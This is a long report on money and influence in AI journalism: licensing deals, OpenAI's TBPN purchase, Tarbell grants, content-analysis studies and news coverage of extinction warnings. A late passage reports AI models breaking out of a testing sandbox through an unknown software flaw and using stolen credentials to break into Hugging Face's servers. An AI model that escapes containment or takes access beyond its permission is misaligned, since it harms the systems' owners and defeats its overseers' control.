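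Google pays for content through a programme that had grown to more than 400 publications by October 2026, according to CNA's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program*. Anthropic relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, until it agreed in November 2026 to pay the Associated Press. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, asked whether this was a one-off or whether more payments would follow. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counted about 280 deals by April 2026 with rights holders of all kinds, including news publishers.

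Publishers want licensing money partly because they are losing readers to AI. Chatbots and search engines now summarise articles, so fewer people click through to the originals. TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* reports that publishers' page views from Google Search fell by 34% in a year. Such losses may make it hard for a publisher to give up a licensing deal.

Still, a licence gives an AI company less day-to-day leverage over a publisher than an advertising budget. An advertiser can often cancel next month's campaign after a bad story, but a licence commits the buyer for years. A People Inc. executive called the company's agreement with Meta a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal", which suggests the payments don't vary with what People Inc. publishes. The pressure is likely to be greatest when a licence is due for renewal, especially if the publisher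 relies on the money. People Inc. reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for one quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors.

News organisations traditionally answer such worries by separating the newsroom from the business side, so that reporters don't negotiate deals and executives don't choose stories. This guards against direct orders better than against self-censorship, because journalists usually know who is paying. Condé Nast's chief executive, for example, revealed its deal with Meta at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. Journalists at *Le Monde* also have a personal stake, because the newspaper shares 25% of its AI licensing revenue with them.

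Publishers that refuse to license their work or can't agree on a price may sue. CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) describes a suit against OpenAI and Microsoft by nine regional publishers that MediaNews Group owns or manages. The publishers allege that the companies copied their work and deprived them of traffic and revenue. Penske Media sued Google over the summaries in its search results. A federal judge dismissed that case on 1 October 2026 but allowed Penske to refile.

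A publisher can sell its work to one AI company while suing another. CNN, which sells its journalism to Google and Meta, is suing Perplexity, an AI search company, for copying its work. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* (2026) lists Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* among Perplexity's other opponents in court. Lawsuits can also end in licensing deals. Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) reported that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* had settled its case against OpenAI through a commercial deal.

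Litigation also creates a financial interest. A newspaper seeking damages from OpenAI may benefit if the public comes to see the company as reckless, just as a newspaper that wants to renew a licensing deal may benefit from staying on good terms with it. An outlet without a deal is therefore not necessarily a neutral standard for judging one that has signed.

### A way to test the effect of licences

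No published study appears to compare coverage of AI at outlets with and without licences. Researchers could adapt the design of the recall study, starting with a list of events that reflected badly on particular AI companies, such as security breaches, court rulings and fines. The list would have to come from official records, because news reports would leave out whatever newspapers had ignored. The researchers would then check which outlets reported each event and how prominently, excluding stories republished from a news agency.

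Suppose that after a newspaper signs a licence with OpenAI, the share of damaging OpenAI events it reports falls by 10 percentage points, while the share of damaging Anthropic events it reports falls by 2. The fall is 8 points larger for OpenAI. At newspapers without licences, it is 3 points larger for OpenAI over the same period, perhaps because readers have grown tired of stories about the company. The best estimate of the licence's effect is the difference between the two, a 5-point reduction in the share of damaging OpenAI events reported. Anthropic is a useful comparison because it paid no news publisher before November 2026.

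This calculation assumes that the newspapers' coverage would have changed in similar ways if none of them had signed. That might be false, since publishers that already like AI may be quicker to sign with AI companies. Researchers could check whether the two groups' coverage was already diverging before the licences began. They should also treat publishers that sued and publishers that neither sued nor signed as separate groups.

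Secret deals would be another difficulty. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) counted 484 websites that stopped blocking GPTBot, the program OpenAI uses to collect web pages, between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licences, but some smaller sites may have signed privately. If researchers counted those sites as unlicensed, they would probably underestimate any effect. They would also miss the investigations that newsrooms never started, where self-censorship may do the most harm.

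### Ownership

OpenAI bought the tech talk show TBPN in April 2026. *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI industry dialogue* (Drop Media, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the price was in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The show had only 58,000 subscribers on YouTube, but its guests have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

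OpenAI was fairly open about why it bought the tech talk show TBPN. In the staff message that OpenAI (2026) published, executive Fidji Simo linked the purchase to her thinking about how the company communicates, and praised TBPN as a place where the conversation about AI happens every day. OpenAI also promised that the show would keep its editorial independence. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts "to go any easier on us".

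Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, the hosts now work for one of the companies they discuss. An owner can decide budgets, pay and whether a show continues, so it has more ways to exert influence than an advertiser. A Fortune commentary (2026) accepted that the conflict of interest was a valid concern but argued that the deeper change was OpenAI's move closer to where people form their opinions. On that view, OpenAI could benefit without interfering in any episode, by learning what influential people in the industry are saying and keeping them in conversation on a channel it owns.

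The promise is also easier to check than most, because TBPN has published hours of material every week since before the sale. Researchers could compare how often the hosts criticised OpenAI and its competitors before and after April 2026. They would need to account for changes in guests, because rivals may be less willing to appear on a show that OpenAI owns.

The other side of the debate also has ownership ties to the media. *Transformer*, a publication about AI, is a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned about the risks of advanced AI, as its main funder and says that the publication retains editorial independence from its funders. The foundation doesn't sell AI, but sympathetic coverage would spread its view of the technology.

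### Grants for journalism

The Tarbell Center's best-known programme is its fellowship for journalists. Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* describes three months of training followed by nine months at a news organisation, with past hosts including *Time*, CBS News and *MIT Technology Review*. Tarbell also offers grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual pieces of reporting. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reports that in October 2026 it announced it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms, media ventures and series about AI by the end of 2027.

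The first of these grants was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at National Public Radio (NPR), the American public broadcaster. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that NPR would separately get another $250,000. Kevin Roose, one of the podcast's hosts, complained in NPR's announcement (NPR, 2026) that most coverage of AI is "either cheerleading or doomsaying".

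Most of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, which manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in donations between 2022 and 2026, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, gave $150,000, or less than 1%.

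Tarbell's total recorded income over those years is about half of what Meta may pay News Corp in a single year. But Tarbell spends its money on journalism about AI, while News Corp can spend its licence money on sports reporters or office rent. A dollar from Tarbell therefore probably has more influence than a dollar from Meta on who covers AI and which stories they pursue.

Tarbell says that it never directs coverage, but it may still influence coverage through the journalists it recruits and the subjects it funds. It advertised its fellowship on a forum for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken existential risk seriously. The advertisement, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, called for people who were "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" and said that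 journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Fellows recruited this way may well already be more worried about AI than other journalists. For one round of its smaller reporting grants, Tarbell asked for work in six areas, including accountability reporting on frontier AI companies and the use of AI by governments and militaries, according to SEJ's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

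Tarbell argued in its appeal to donors on Manifund that newsrooms cannot afford long investigations of AI companies and that important stories would otherwise go unreported. Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of the safety movement's fears, was less sure when he reviewed Tarbell for potential donors in 2025. He wrote that he never had trouble finding technology reporting, although he thought the world needed better journalism and was happy for Tarbell to receive more money. Another reviewer, Marius Hobbhahn, had spoken to several Tarbell journalists for their articles and thought that they often asked better questions than their senior colleagues and made fewer factual errors. As a source, Hobbhahn is well placed to judge their accuracy, but he is also a funder who gave Tarbell $10,000.

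AI companies give to journalism too, though mainly to help newsrooms use AI. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed another $5 million and $3 million in technology credits over two years to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. OpenAI's head of intellectual property said its partnerships with local news "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft together put up $10 million in grants and credits for metropolitan newspapers (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024). Part of that money pays for specialists who build AI tools in newsrooms. The project later added the investigative newsroom ProPublica and the publisher of *The Boston Globe* (Lenfest Institute, 2025).

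These grants could create goodwill towards the donors or make a newsroom reliant on their software. They could also make journalists more sceptical, since those who use a chatbot every day see its mistakes. Nonprofit newsrooms would lose the most if a donor left. *Funding the News*, a 2018 working paper from two American universities, described most of them as highly dependent on foundations.

### OpenAI's complaint about an NBC story

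The best-documented dispute over these grants began in the autumn of 2025, when NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the article's author was a Tarbell fellow and that one of the nonprofits in the article, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor. NBC then added a disclosure to the article. Tani (2025) wrote in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself.

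The financial link between the institute and the article was weaker than the complaint might suggest. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records that the institute's $150,000 was for Tarbell's grants to established journalists, not the fellowship. But money for one programme can free up money for another, so some connection remains, and NBC's readers had good reason to want to know about it.

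Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a strict firewall separates the center's funding from its fellows' work and that host newsrooms have total autonomy. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. Coefficient Giving said it has no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that fellows answer to editors at their host publications. Tani also noted that some fellows' work had been positive about AI and some had criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

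Those replies answer the charge that donors dictate stories, but critics also object that newsrooms accept free labour from people with a particular outlook, and a firewall around each article does little about that. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* argued that outside funding amplifies the fellows' coverage, and pointed to the major layoffs that NBC announced in October 2025. If a newsroom cuts its own staff while a donor pays for a reporter on AI, AI will take up a larger share of its coverage even if nobody interferes with any article. Tani thought editors might want to think twice about such arrangements when trust in the media is at a record low. His own outlet, Semafor, had ended an agreement with a Tarbell fellow after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

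Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and some outlets already practise it. *Transformer*'s article "Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban" disclosed that the organiser of the statement was a donor to *Transformer*'s publisher. *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*'s report on Google's licensing programme mentioned that the newspaper's parent company also owns Axios, one of the participants. Such notes let readers allow for possible bias, but don't show whether the money changed the story.

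Partial disclosure can mislead readers. Vox Media, which publishes The Verge, has a licensing deal with OpenAI and has also hosted Tarbell fellows. If a fellow's article about OpenAI disclosed only the fellowship, readers would expect a bias against the company without being told that the publisher also has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

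## What news coverage says and whom it quotes

Money from AI companies or donors could affect how much newspapers write about extinction and about job losses, and whose opinions they print. Researchers measure these features of coverage through content analysis, sorting many articles into categories under fixed rules and counting the articles in each.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, which ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a product was meant to solve. Right-leaning outlets paid more attention to economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning outlets to discrimination, bias and privacy.

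Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, most of them chief executives or other senior managers. Academics made up 17%. Industry sources outnumbered government ones six to one, so government supplied 5% or 6%. Everyone else, including advocacy groups, made up the remaining 45% or so. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gave the 33% as a share of articles, but the researchers later described it as a share of unique sources. The two measures can differ a lot because one article may quote several people.

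### Academics with company ties

Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, searched 114 news outlets up to September 2019 for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% who had an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. A reader who sees the word "professor" may nonetheless assume that the speaker is independent of the industry.

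The ten most mentioned academics accounted for 77% of mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the academics in each country were never mentioned. An academic's citation count did not predict how often journalists mentioned them.

Technology journalists gave Brennen and colleagues some practical reasons for this. Companies have large press offices, and one reporter estimated getting at least one email a day mentioning AI. Reporters on tight deadlines go back to people who answer quickly and speak well. Some also reuse quotations from other outlets, so a researcher who appears in one article soon appears in several. But the causation may partly run the other way, because companies were hiring well-known academics, and an academic might have been in the news before joining Google's DeepMind.

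Independent academics probably made up less than 17% of sources in the British coverage. Sources are hard to sort by employer. One coder might count Dan Hendrycks as an advocate, and another as industry because of his advisory work. The rule for classifying such people could noticeably change a table of sources.

### How an article gets its category

Researchers start with a codebook that lists and defines the categories. They also decide what to code, such as whole articles, individual claims or the people quoted. Two people then code the same sample separately, and the researchers check how well the two coders agree.

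Simple percentage agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose that two coders each label 8 out of 100 articles as being about extinction, but only 4 of those articles are the same. They agree on 92 articles, because both of them left 88 unlabelled. Yet at least one of them thought that 12 articles were about extinction, and they disagree about 8 of those 12. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

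alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha measures how well coders agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. Two coders who each applied the label to a random 8% of articles would disagree on about 15% of all articles. These two disagree on 8%, so their alpha is about 0.46.

Recent studies give most of the coding to a language model because two people can't read 40,000 articles closely. The researchers give the model the text and definitions, have it assign labels, and compare a sample of those labels with human ones. Recall is the share of the human-labelled cases that the model also found. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the human ones. If people labelled 100 claims as existential risk, and the model found 70 of those and wrongly added 40 others, its recall would be 70% and its precision 64%. The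 F1 score, which combines the two, would be 0.67. The model's total of 110 would still be close to the human total of 100, because the 30 missed cases would offset most of the 40 wrong additions.

### Extinction, other harms and benefits

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used this approach on 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that mentioned any effect of AI, good or bad, and summarise every harm in each one. It found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers separately sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories, with agreement (alpha) of 0.97, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

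The model was much less reliable than the human labellers. Its average F1 score across all the categories was 0.60, so the researchers reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the human-labelled cases. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles that mention a harm | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
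| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, instructions for weapons | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

An article can count in several rows. Economic risks, which include job losses, appeared in 25.3% of the articles that mentioned a harm, about three and a half times the share that mentioned existential risks.

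Many articles also mentioned benefits. GPT-4o found some effect of AI in 76% of all the articles but a harm in only 38%. The 38% with an effect but no harm presumably mentioned only benefits, and some of the articles about harms will also have mentioned benefits.

These figures probably overstate how much of the news was about extinction, because the existential category included loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, and an article counted even if it gave the subject only one sentence. But the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared, and newspapers that charge readers might cover extinction more than free ones do. The sample also had no outlets from Latin America and included only articles in English.

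Even so, a few labeling errors can't explain the gap between 7% and 51%. The gap counts against the idea that warnings of extinction had pushed present harms out of the news by 2024. It doesn't settle Kayser-Bril's complaint, which is mainly about politicians. Present harms might also have received even more coverage if nobody had talked about extinction.

### One article under two schemes

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second analysis by the same three researchers, instead used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers found 12,385 articles that mentioned a harm, from outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They covered the same dates as the 27-country study and collected articles in nearly the same way, so many of the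 articles probably appear in both.

An invented article shows the effect of changing categories. In this example, a newspaper reports on a parliamentary hearing about AI. A company executive tells members that AI will help cure cancer. A researcher warns that it could escape human control and kill everyone. A trade union official expects call-centre workers to lose their jobs, and a teacher complains that her school's chatbot gets simple sums wrong.

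| Claim in the article | Category in the 27-country study | Category in the six-country study |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help to cure cancer | None, because it is a benefit | None, because it is a benefit |
| AI could kill everyone | Existential | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Call-centre workers will lose their jobs | Societal | Socioeconomic and environmental |
| The chatbot gets sums wrong | System and operational, which the results leave out | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

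In the 27-country study, this article would count toward existential risk. In the six-country study, it would fall into a category that would also include an article about the chatbot alone. That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, which makes the figure a very poor measure of concern about extinction. A headline figure for "AI risk" would be an even worse measure, because it would include articles that contained only the union official's warning.

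The definition of the safety and failures category was too broad to separate claims about extinction from claims about bad arithmetic. GPT-4o's labels for the category matched the human labels perfectly in a sample of 300 claims (an F1 score of 1.00), but only because the model and the people had applied the same broad definition in the same way.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

The choice of categories can appear to reverse a political difference. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets in North America mentioned societal risks more than other outlets did, in 58.8% of their articles about harms. In the six-country study, right-leaning American outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental risks less than any others did, at 25.7%. This is probably because the 27-country study's societal category included political manipulation, whereas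 the MIT scheme puts manipulation under malicious use. Right-leaning American outlets mentioned malicious use the most, at 43.1%.

In the examples Allaham and colleagues give, right-leaning outlets worried that governments would make AI "woke" or use it to remove conservative ideas from the internet, while left-leaning outlets worried about far-right propaganda and mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. Both might count as coverage of bias or misuse, but readers would come away with very different ideas of who was in danger.

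The two sides were closer on extinction. Across the 27 countries, 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about harms mentioned an existential risk, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. The figure for right-leaning outlets in Australia and its neighbours was 23.1%, but it comes from too few articles to be strong evidence. In the safety and failures category, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards.

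### Caution in North American news

The tone of coverage also varies by region. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They drew the articles from a subscription database, so the sample could include paywalled newspapers such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

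Piper and Pearman asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to state the moral of each story in one sentence and then reduce that sentence to a few keywords. Keywords such as "risk", "privacy" and "justice" counted as caution, and those such as "growth" and "progress" as innovation. When people checked the keywords for 100 articles, they judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant. But the two models often produced different words, and their rankings of the most common keywords overlapped only modestly.

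North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. To find out whether AI was the reason, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles that their search for "AI" had found but were mainly about something else. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. For articles about other subjects, the chance was even higher in North America, at 40.8%, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5.0 points. They concluded that the original gap mostly reflects a general habit of negative reporting in North America.

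That conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. First, the sentiment question, as published, is about how a story portrays AI, not how gloomy the story is overall. If the models answered the same question about the comparison articles, those articles are weaker evidence of a general habit. Second, the adjustment may remove too much. An article that portrays AI as dangerous will usually have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for that portrayal removes some genuine concern about AI along with any general pessimism.

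The result also doesn't show that North American newspapers write more about extinction, because stories about human extinction and facial recognition could both have the keyword "responsibility". In North American coverage, stories about politics, law, media and entertainment were the most negative, while those about healthcare, finance and computer chips were generally more positive. This pattern suggests more worry about elections, copyright and deepfakes than about superintelligence. Journalists also have a commercial stake in how AI affects the media.

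### Topics that software finds for itself

Researchers can derive categories from the text instead of writing them in advance. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software that places words close together when they occur in similar contexts and then looks for clusters. They read typical examples from each cluster and named it. They applied the method to 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and to about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Because a newspaper article may cover several subjects, they analysed only the text within two sentences of a term such as "chatbot" or "artificial intelligence".

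A good deal of AI news isn't about dangers. The software found many clusters, including ones about computer chips, smart speakers, job replacement, racial bias and the Hollywood strike. Newspapers tended to write more about devices and other components of AI, and Twitter users more about social issues.

Broad labels are a problem here too. Anthis and colleagues called one newspaper cluster "X-risk Campaigns" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The words closest to it include both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". Someone can campaign against weapons that choose their own targets without believing that AI will wipe out humanity, so the cluster probably combines two movements.

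### Changes after ChatGPT

These studies can't measure how much the news changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Both analyses by Allaham and colleagues combine articles from January 2022 to October 2024 into a single figure for each category, and Piper and Pearman also combine their whole period. Piper and Pearman's summary of earlier research suggests that coverage concentrated on productivity and efficiency before chatbots and became more negative afterwards.

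The amount of coverage matters as well as its content. Allaham and colleagues cite several studies that found a sharp rise in news about AI. If the number of AI articles triples and the share about existential risk stays at 3%, readers will still come across three times as many articles about that risk.

There is less evidence about whom reporters quote. The British count dates from 2018 and the count of academics stops in September 2019, so neither shows whether reporters now quote groups such as MIRI and ControlAI more often. The later studies classify what an article mentions, not who said it. An extinction warning from Sam Altman would get the same label as one from a PauseAI volunteer, so these studies don't show how much of the alarm comes from AI companies.

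The most recent article in any of the counts described here is from October 2024, even though two of the papers were published in 2026. The counts miss, for example, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face and the public warnings from employees of AI companies. The 7% figure for existential risk may well be out of date.

### Why the text cannot show what readers think

Allaham and colleagues cite earlier research on how coverage affects opinion, but they studied only articles themselves. A count of articles doesn't show how many people read each one or whether those readers already agreed with it.

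When coverage and public worry rise together, that doesn't show that the coverage caused the worry. If newspapers double their coverage of extinction in a year and worry about it also doubles, the articles may have caused the worry, editors may have commissioned more articles because readers were worried, or an alarming incident may have increased both. Comparing the readers of different outlets has a similar weakness, because people choose what to read. If readers of right-leaning newspapers are more afraid of extinction, they may have been more afraid before they subscribed.

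Researchers who want to know what the public thinks about AI therefore usually ask people directly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments, while only 3.2% analysed news. Counting articles could still help explain a change in opinion if researchers also surveyed the same readers before and after the coverage and knew who had seen it.

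## How warnings became news, 2023 to 2026

Counting articles gives a warning that led the evening news the same weight as one that got a paragraph on an inside page. Case histories can show who gave a warning, what had just happened and who repeated it. The best-known warnings about AI between 2023 and 2026 were open letters, a book, a film and the resignations of a few researchers. All were attempts to get news coverage without paying for it, with very different results.

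### Spring 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The letter's simple demand and famous signatories made it easy to report, and it got worldwide coverage, though no laboratory paused.

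Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, *TIME* published an article in which he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The next day, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and some people in the briefing room laughed.

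Four researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected to how the pause letter cited a 2021 paper they had co-written on the dangers of large language models. They wrote that the harm came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text. They wanted rules that made companies open and accountable, and thought talk of powerful future minds distracted from this.

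In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks. He was already one of the most honoured scientists in the field, though his Nobel Prize came the following year. His departure gave journalists a story about a person, which an open letter with a thousand names could not. His public change of mind also helped. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner.

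The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction followed on 30 May. CNN complained in a media newsletter that week that newsrooms had treated it as just another headline, and that some major outlets had no article about it on their homepages. It compared this with early 2020, when newsrooms reported on the coronavirus without conveying how serious it might become.

The comparison assumes that the signatories were right, which editors had no way to check. The statement also gave reporters little to write about after the first day. It contained no new finding or specific proposal, and many of the signatories had given similar warnings before. An outbreak produces new cases to report every day, but the statement offered only expert opinions, which other experts disputed.

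### The lull

In November 2023, Britain responded to the warnings by holding an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where more than two dozen countries acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Extinction then seems to have faded from the news for about two years, though nobody appears to have measured the drop in coverage.

One likely reason is that the warnings concerned the future and nothing dramatic had yet happened to support them. Chatbots' mistakes made them look foolish more often than dangerous. Political leaders also changed the subject. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

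Two senior researchers left OpenAI in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever was its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike co-led the team responsible for controlling future superintelligence. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, but Lichtenberg argues that much of the public saw the departures as an internal company matter because they followed the board's brief removal of Sam Altman six months earlier. Sutskever's farewell message gave no reason to think otherwise, since he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI.

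### A book, a statement and a film

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. A new book gives editors a reason to cover an old argument again, through interviews and reviews. Reviews also give critics space in the same publications, and several reviewers found the book's argument overconfident.

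The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence came out a month later, and much of the coverage was about who had signed it. Computer scientists had signed similar statements before, but Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice had not. Their unusual agreement made it difficult to present the demand for a ban as a cause of the left or the right. But a headline about who signed leaves little room for the argument for a ban.

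*The AI Doc*, a documentary that reached cinemas in March 2026, gave the argument much more time. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, interviewed people who expected disaster, people who expected great benefits and the heads of several AI companies. Neither the pessimists nor the optimists controlled the edit, and the film's subtitle calls Roher an "apocaloptimist". A documentary can explain loss of control better than a three-minute news item, but it reaches only people who choose to watch it.

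The book, the statement and the film all got attention, but they caused far less public alarm than there was in September 2026. That month Robert Wright, a well-known magazine journalist, also had a new book out about the dangers of AI. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* compared the book's attitude and tone with those of the resignation post that was widely covered in the news at the time.

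### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 journalists finally had an incident to report. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the outside world. Gold (2026) explained in the CNN report *What went wrong* that the sandbox was not completely cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software they were allowed to use, got out, and broke into Hugging Face's servers with the help of stolen credentials. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into real computer systems.

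A break-in is easier to report than a forecast. Gold could describe a victim and a sequence of events, and ask a security analyst at Georgetown University what OpenAI should have done differently. She compared AI testing with research on dangerous viruses, where strict rules are meant to keep the viruses inside the laboratory. Three years before it reported this actual escape, CNN had used the pandemic as a comparison to explain why a one-sentence warning signed by experts deserved more attention.

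*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter by AI company employees, came out the same month. Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους* lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They wrote that society might need the option of gaining time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Some headlines presented the letter as a call to slow down immediately, which is a stronger demand than the signatories made.

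The letter had more signatories, and more senior ones, than any previous warning from inside the companies. It appeared soon after the break-in and got plenty of coverage. But it took a single resignation, two months later, to get people discussing the dangers of AI with friends who had no interest in technology.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics at Cambridge. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He had spent about three years in the industry, mostly at OpenAI, with the last four months at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he barely had an online presence and that a former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns about AI.

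On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to Gizmodo, he had already given the story to *The Wall Street Journal* as an exclusive. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces the post's central passages. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He said that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade and were not saying so as a marketing stunt, and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

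In the rest of the thread, which Yeniçağ published in Turkish under the headline *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon explained why people would build something they feared. He thought that many at OpenAI had never fully taken in the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble that no private company should take. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories to control the pace, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more feasible. But he thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

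He had been less hopeful in his interview with the *Journal*. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports his view that events could be out of control by the end of 2027. He also told the *Journal* that he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere.

Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By the next day, the announcement had over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop*. It later passed 170 million. These figures are views, not people, and X can count the same person more than once. The first day's figure was about 19 times the total for Leike's post.

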